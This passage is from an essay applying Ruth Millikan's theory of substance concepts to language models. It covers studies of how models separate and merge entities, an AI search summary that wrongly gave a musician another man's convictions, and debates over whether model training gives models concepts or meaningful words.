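Suppose the texts mention each of the two John Bakers ten times. All ten mentions of the actor are nearest to the actor's average, but so are two mentions of the musician. The actor's cluster then contains 12 mentions, ten of them his, so its purity is 0.83 and its inverse purity is 1. The musician's cluster contains the other eight mentions, all of them his, so its purity is 1 and its inverse purity is 0.8.

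Low purity is rather like equivocation, because the states for different people are mixed together, and low inverse purity is rather like redundancy, because the states for one person are scattered. The second comparison is looser, since every mention has to go into some cluster, and a mention that leaves the musician's cluster ends up in somebody else's, as it did here. The method can also miss a clean split in the states for one thing, because it uses only one average for each thing. If a model's states for the morning star were well apart from its states for the evening star, with nothing else nearby, Venus could still get a perfect score.

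Sakata and colleagues combined the two scores into one, with a maximum of 1, and averaged it over easier and harder names. For names that several things share, GPT-2 scored 0.80 in its best layer and the other models almost 0.9. For things that have several names, GPT-2 scored 0.66 and the others slightly over 0.8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state are mixed together before the first layer of Llama-2 7B but clearly separate by the eighth. Since the word is the same, the model must be getting the difference from the rest of the sentence. The models did worst on things whose names look nothing alike. For example, Llama-2 7B scored 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, whose other names include "Taugrés".

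These scores are less impressive than they look. When the researchers replaced the model's states with random numbers, the score for shared names was still 0.67, because random numbers differ from one mention of "Georgia" to the next. For things with several names, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers scored 0.61, so GPT-2 was hardly better. The larger models clearly beat both. But linear discriminant analysis, the technique that reduced their states to 20 numbers, uses the correct answers to find the combinations that best separate different things. The results therefore show that a model's states contain enough information to distinguish the two Georgias, but not that the model itself distinguishes them this way.

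For Millikan, what matters is whether the model uses the difference. Sakata and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked Llama-2 7B for the founding dates and headquarters of various organizations, using different names for the same organization. On average, 71% of the answers agreed when the names were similar, compared with 39% when they were very different. The model dated the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 and the "Red Crescent" to 1919. This looks like redundancy, with different information stored under each name. It would be hard to detect by Millikan's method, because the wrong dates make one organization look like two.

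In the other test, they copied a larger Llama-2 model's state for, say, San Diego into a question about whether X was San Diego or San Francisco. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it can use the information in these states. But how well a thing's states were separated only weakly predicted whether the model chose correctly, with a correlation of 0.18. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's concepts directly from its clusters.

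### Two people called Oghul Qaimish

Historians of the Mongol world face both kinds of confusion. The records are in many languages and scripts, so one ruler can appear under names with little in common. Two different people also appear as "Oghul Qaimish". Chen and Zhang (2026) built a test from such cases in *When Names Cross Scripts*. They gave a model two names from the records and asked whether both belonged to the same person, allowing it to answer that this was unclear.

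The main comparison used 108 pairs of names. In half the pairs, both names belonged to the same person, and in the other half they belonged to two different people. In one condition, the models received only the names and their languages and scripts. In another, they also received a short description of each person, such as their family, office and dates. Each description came from a source for that name and could not mention the person's other names or say which people were identical. In a third condition, the models received the descriptions without the names. The percentages show how often the models answered correctly, and "unclear" always counted as wrong.

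| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 94% | 88% |

Five of the pairs were different people with exactly the same name. Given only the names, the five models got none right in 25 attempts. With the descriptions, they got 24 right and answered "unclear" once.

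Most of the models didn't merge people just because their names matched. All 15 of Luna, Sol and Gemini's failures on names alone were "unclear" answers, which are sensible when two identical names are the only evidence. Terra also answered "unclear" at least twice, but it may have merged up to three of its five pairs. Only Qwen3-8B, a small open model that never answered "unclear", certainly merged people. It merged all five pairs when given only the names, but kept all five apart when given the descriptions.

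Over the whole test, Qwen3-8B made 13 mistakes when it had both names and descriptions, all of them mergers of two different people. It had kept ten of these pairs apart when it saw only the descriptions, so adding the names led it to merge them. The overall drop in accuracy from 94% to 88% could be due to chance, but it is striking that all the errors went in the same direction. In four of the ten cases, the model's explanation mentioned that the two people had conflicting dates, offices, places or families, yet it still answered that they were the same. According to Millikan's proposal about people, a conflict like this should make a thinker distrust the identification.

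The other models' near-perfect scores show that they can use evidence about identity when asked to. But for Millikan, recognizing a thing means combining information about it, which takes no explicit judgment of identity. A model might correctly answer that there were two people called Oghul Qaimish, and then combine their lives when asked for a biography.

### A fiddler and another man's criminal record

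In late 2025, without being asked whether two men were the same, Google's search engine produced an AI-written summary that falsely stated that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, among other offences, and was on the national sex offender registry. The Sipekne'katik First Nation canceled one of his concerts because of the summary. It later apologized, in a letter quoted by The Globe and Mail, for "mistaken identity caused by an AI error".

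MacIsaac told The Canadian Press (2025) that the false content came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. By the following spring, Google's results supported his account, because a search for the offences of a Newfoundland man with that surname now brought up a warning about the incorrect link (National Post, *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, 2026). 105.9 The Region's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reported in August that he had ended the lawsuit, so no court ruled on his claims against Google.

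The summary clearly merged information about two people, but it is less clear whether the model behind it had an equivocal concept of MacIsaac. Google's summaries draw on web pages, and the company said that such errors can happen when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The model's weights may have been fine, and it may have taken an article about one man to be about the other, as you might mistake Jim for Bill across a room. In people, a mistake like this leads to an equivocal concept if they remember what they wrongly learned. Here, the concert's organizers remembered it. Millikan counts believing what one is told as a way of making judgments, and by believing the summary, the organizers added another man's criminal convictions to their concept of MacIsaac.

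### Names that belong to nobody

A concept can also fail because it refers to nothing. Chemists once described air as "dephlogisticated", and doctors called people "bilious" because of a supposed excess of bile. Millikan points out that we no longer think either word, in its original sense, picks out a real property. She suggests that a concept may be empty if people can apply it in only a few different ways.

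A language model that only reads text can't easily use this sign. Balesni and colleagues invented Hay and gave their models 30 wordings of one made-up fact, Hay's birthplace. A reader might take these for 30 witnesses who agree. Agreement is evidence of a real thing only if the methods that produce it are independent, and a model may have no way to tell whether the texts it learned from were independent.

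When a name is new to the model, nothing in the weights can settle whether it belongs to the user's neighbor or to nobody. The name still calls up the template for people, which has slots for a birthplace, an occupation and perhaps a spouse. If the model fills these in without information about anyone, it produces the kind of plausible but false biography that chatbots sometimes write.

On Millikan's theory, an invented biography is a different failure from the summary about MacIsaac. The convictions in that summary were another man's, so one could correct it by working out which facts belonged to whom. The details in an invented biography don't come from information about any particular person. Even if someone with that name exists and some of the details happen to fit, the model has not been collecting information about that person.

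## Helen Keller and concepts acquired through words alone

A language model trained only on text has never directly encountered any of the people and things described in it. If this prevents the model from collecting information about them, it has no substance concepts, however well it distinguishes the two Georgias. Millikan has a reason to think that a lack of direct contact need not prevent this, which she illustrates with Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind. Keller's teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her English by touch, and Keller later read and wrote in braille.

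Keller wrote fluently, and she mentioned clouds, the color red and the sound of a trumpet. In her 2025 post on unicepts, Millikan asks whether Keller used these words to express the same concepts as other people do, or whether it was "not really English that she wrote". She answers that people can think of the same thing in very different ways. In the terms of the 2000 book, Keller shared many concepts with other English speakers but had different conceptions, because she got most of her information through touch and vibration.

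### Hearing about a thing as a way of perceiving it

Millikan (2000), in *Substance Concepts Through Language*, argues that we perceive things through speech, much as we perceive them through light. Rain feels a certain way on your skin and makes a certain sound on the roof. When it falls on English speakers, it can also sound like "Hey, guys, it's raining!" Millikan thinks what you perceive depends partly on where you direct your attention, and that no single layer of the world is the one you perceive directly. She answers the objection that you hear a sentence and not the rain by arguing that you could equally say you hear only a sound when rain falls on the roof, or see only a screen when Bill Clinton is on television.

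Millikan supports this with facts about children. A child starting to talk has no concept of belief yet, so it can't work out what its mother intends it to believe. It also has little awareness of the separate sounds that make up words. Millikan concludes that the child simply takes in what is happening in the world, just as it sees without knowing anything about light. She also cites evidence that adults are more likely to believe what they hear or read while doing another task, such as counting backwards by threes. This suggests that we believe what we are told unless we make an effort not to.

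Millikan accepts that being told about something differs from seeing it. If you see a cat, you also see where it is, which you usually don't learn from hearing about it. But television doesn't show you where the newscaster is either. Speech is also wrong much more often than sight. Millikan compares false sentences to illusions, such as an oar that looks bent in water. The comparison is rather strained, because water bends light in a regular way, whereas a liar can say anything. However, her theory of concepts only requires that believing what people say is a way of picking up information about things, whether or not speech counts as a kind of perception.

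### The African dormouse

Even if you had never heard of African dormice before reading this sentence, Millikan would say that you now have a concept of them. You know from the name that they are animals, so you know you can ask what they eat and how long they live, but not what their melting point is. You can also recognize the name when you hear it again and add what you learn to what you already know. Millikan sympathizes with people who find this unintuitive, but she sees no later point at which the concept suddenly becomes a real one.

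A name and a template are not enough to give you a concept of a real thing. Papineau and Shea point out that a concept couldn't have the purpose of tracking dormice if everyone who ever had it had only heard other people use the word. Dormice must have played a part in the concept's history. If a hoaxer had invented dormice, you would have the same name and the same template, but your concept would be empty.

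Millikan's view may sound like Saul Kripke's theory of names. In his theory, a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to, and later speakers pass the reference on, each intending to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Millikan's view also resembles that of Hilary Putnam, who argued that he could talk about elms even though he couldn't tell them from beeches, because experts could. Tyler Burge similarly thinks that what you are thinking about can depend on how your community uses a word.

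Millikan agrees with Putnam and Burge that other people matter, but rejects the idea that you borrow your concept from someone who really has it. She says you can really think of dormice with the help of other people, just as you really see Bill Clinton with the help of a television. Those people must at some time have been able to recognize dormice and have used the name to pass on information about them. But they needn't have been experts, and you needn't intend to defer to them or to use the name as they did. This last point matters for language models because philosophers disagree about whether models have any intentions.

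### What makes a concept about one thing and not another

In her reply to her commentators, Millikan says that "inborn concept-tuning mechanisms" connect our concepts with things. Your intentions don't determine what your eyes are for, and she thinks the same is true of your concepts. On her view, their purpose depends on the proper function of these mechanisms, which is what natural selection selected them to do. Evolution gave you mechanisms for learning to recognize people, though it can't have prepared you for each person you meet. Papineau and Shea explain that if such a mechanism produces an ability to recognize a new face in the way that led to its past successes, that ability has the purpose of recognizing that face.

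A concept's history determines which person it is about. In *Reply to Nick Shea*, Millikan imagines that Bing meets Tweedledee, Bang meets Tweedledum, and both Bing and Bang observe and remember exactly the same things. Bing still has a unicept of Tweedledee and Bang has one of Tweedledum because each man's information came from the person he met, and no description stored in either man's head could explain the difference.

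A source may not always be definite enough. In his commentary, Shea doubts that checking one's judgments for coherence can make reference determinate enough. He accepts that Millikan's rich stock of real kinds helps, but asks whether it covers a short-lived musical genre or a particular shade of color. Millikan replies that a genre is a real kind, since its compositions share features for good reasons and composers learn from one another. She says colors are properties, not real kinds. Her reply answers the question about the genre but doesn't explain how a thought comes to be about one shade rather than a similar one.

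The problem also arises for ordinary kinds. Everything you learn from a cat comes from that cat, from cats and from mammals. Millikan can say that the template you apply determines which of these you are tracking. But if the template has to specify that you are tracking a species and not a larger group, it helps determine what your concept is about, which is what she didn't want descriptions to do. Shea raises a similar worry about Millikan's more recent suggestion that some mechanisms set targets for unicepts.

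### An argument that language models qualify

A search for statements by Millikan about language models found none. The closest is her passing remark about computers in 1998. The following argument therefore applies her theory to a case that she has not discussed:

1. Text carries natural information about people and things.
2. A language model gathers this information by subject.
3. The model uses what it has gathered when it meets the same subject again.
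4. Training has given the model the function of doing this.

If all four premises are true, the model has substance concepts that it acquired entirely through words, as you did with the dormouse.

Millikan uses "natural information" to mean roughly what one state of the world shows about another because the two are really connected. A guidebook lists a museum as closed on Mondays because someone found out that it is. Text also contains mistakes and fiction, but so did the books Keller read. A model's connection to the museum is indirect, but according to Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that our own connection to Aristotle is no more direct. The first premise therefore seems safe.

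The second and third premises are true to some extent, since models often combine what they have learned about a thing, but sometimes fail to do so or keep it under separate names. Humans also have equivocal and redundant concepts, so these failures don't show that models have no concepts. They are a reason to judge subject by subject whether a model has a concept.

Keller's case gives the argument only limited support. It shows that someone can have a concept of clouds without seeing them. But Keller could touch, smell and taste things, and she was born with the same concept-tuning mechanisms as anyone else. A text-trained model has neither these senses nor these inborn mechanisms, so the argument depends heavily on its fourth premise.

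### Whether training selects for tracking things or words

The fourth premise is needed because Millikan distinguishes abilities from dispositions. If a system happened to collect facts about Paris in one place, but nothing had shaped it to do so, it would not have the ability to reidentify Paris.

Training may not be able to give a model functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that most such theories derive functions from natural selection or "some other similar process". Training seems similar enough, since it repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions. But Millikan's account of learned abilities also requires an inherited learning mechanism that evolution selected for. Models have no such ancestry, although engineers do keep and copy training methods that worked. Millikan also invites readers who prefer another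 theory of function to use it instead.

If training gives a model functions, these may concern only words. Grindrod accepts that models' outputs are meaningful but denies that learning to predict text gives a model a function directed at the world. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict this language well and produce plausible new text in it. He concludes that prediction alone is not the right sort of training to give a model a function directed at the world. Patrick Butlin took a similar view in 2021, though he has since modified it.

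This thought experiment is less decisive than it looks. On Millikan's theory, functions depend on what actually happened, and the same learning mechanism can produce abilities with different purposes, as it does when Bing and Bang meet different people. A model of English keeps its store of facts about Paris because the store helps it predict texts about Paris. The store helps because those texts largely agree, and they agree largely because they are all about one city. Paris is therefore part of why the model has the store, whereas nothing comparable is true of a model trained on the empty language.

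A better objection concerns what counts as success. A frog that snaps at a speck of dirt gets nothing to eat, however much the speck looked like a fly. But training rewards a model as much for correctly predicting a false sentence about Paris as for correctly predicting a true one. It also rewards a model for keeping track of Sherlock Holmes in the same way as for keeping track of Napoleon. This suggests that the model's function is to match what people write, whether or not it is true.

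But models can tell the two Georgias apart, so they can't be tracking only words. They might instead track something like what the philosopher Gareth Evans called a naming practice, the body of information that a community associates with a named thing. A practice usually corresponds to a real thing, so a model that tracks one will normally track the other. The exception is when a whole community is mistaken. If everyone took Sherlock Holmes for a real detective, there would be a practice but no detective for the model to track.

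Someone who has only read about Aristotle is arguably tracking a naming practice too. Millikan can answer that this reader uses mechanisms that evolution selected for keeping track of real things, including through words. A model and a human could then have the same facts about Aristotle, organized in the same way, but only the human would definitely have a concept of him. This follows from making concepts depend on history, but it is uncomfortable if the two can do all the same things with what they know.

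Later training may strengthen the case for models. After training a model to predict text, developers usually have people rate its answers, and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when the raters judge whether answers are true, this training can give a model a function that involves the world. They also suggest that a model might acquire such functions from examples in its context, or by learning the rules of a game from records of play. Grindrod objects that it would be odd for training on ratings, a relatively marginal procedure, to make all the difference, because models were already impressive without it.

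That point is persuasive about where the models' skills come from, but less so about their functions. A little selection can give an existing mechanism a new function if the selection helps explain why the mechanism is now the way it is. The more serious problem is that raters can be wrong, and training then rewards answers that only seem true to them. So human ratings bring the model's function closer to tracking Paris, but it isn't clear that they make tracking Paris its function. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on functions.

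### Meaningful words without concepts

Most of the published debate is about whether the words that models produce mean anything, which is a different question from whether models have concepts. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, uses the example of someone who knows no Swahili saying "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") to show that you can say something true without knowing what you are saying. Millikan also thinks that animals can have substance concepts without any words. So a model could produce meaningful sentences about dormice whether or not it had a concept of them.

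Grindrod uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that models' words are meaningful. On this theory, people keep reproducing a word because it serves some purpose for both speakers and hearers, and the word's meaning depends on this history. No particular thought has to accompany each use. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, the words' history plays no part in producing the shapes. But a language model produces a word because it learned from an enormous record of how people used that word. Grindrod thinks this connects the model's output to the word's history in the right way, though he admits the connection is unlike the human one. His argument requires only that the words have functions, so it can succeed even if tracking dormice is not one of the model's functions.

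Steffen Koch reaches a similar conclusion from Kripke's theory. As Green describes his argument, a model's training connects its use of "Obama" to a chain of speakers that goes back to Obama. Kripke's theory also requires speakers to intend to preserve the reference. Koch requires only that they not intend to use the name differently, a condition that a model without intentions meets. Green thinks this is too weak. If someone told you that she didn't intend to refer to anyone when she said "Obama", you would doubt that she had referred to him.

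Green's own argument doesn't need these intentions. He says models are sensitive to grammar and so at least perform what J. L. Austin called phatic acts, in which a speaker utters words as words of a language. Words used this way keep their ordinary meaning, as they do when you repeat the Swahili sentence. The argument applies to words like "every" and "not" as well as names, and it leaves open whether the model understands any of them.

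Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's use of names continues the human chain of use. He thinks its outputs can still be true or false because of the intentions behind the model's design. Reference of this kind is derivative. A designer can likewise intend a thermometer to show the temperature without giving it a concept of temperature.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, disagree with all of these views. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have the right ones. Millikan would reject the first premise, since she thinks a word gets its meaning from its history of use, not from what is in the speaker's mind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider disputes about these models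 to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which more experiments may not resolve.

### What images and robot bodies would add

Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can recognize the thing itself and add new information about it, while consumers only use what others have supplied. Grindrod thinks that text-trained models are always consumers, as we all are with the name "Aristotle". A model that could also take in images would have another way of recognizing some things, and could check a caption against a picture. It would also have new ways to get confused, as in Millikan's example of someone who wrongly takes a voice on the telephone and a figure glimpsed on the beach for the same person.

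Images alone wouldn't settle what the model's function is. If training rewards a model only for producing the caption that a person wrote, reproducing a false caption earns as much reward as reproducing a true one. But a robot that learns to fetch a particular cup fails if it brings the wrong one, whatever anyone has written about it, so its training would select for keeping track of the cup itself. That training would do much less for the robot's concept of Aristotle, which would still depend on words, as ours does.
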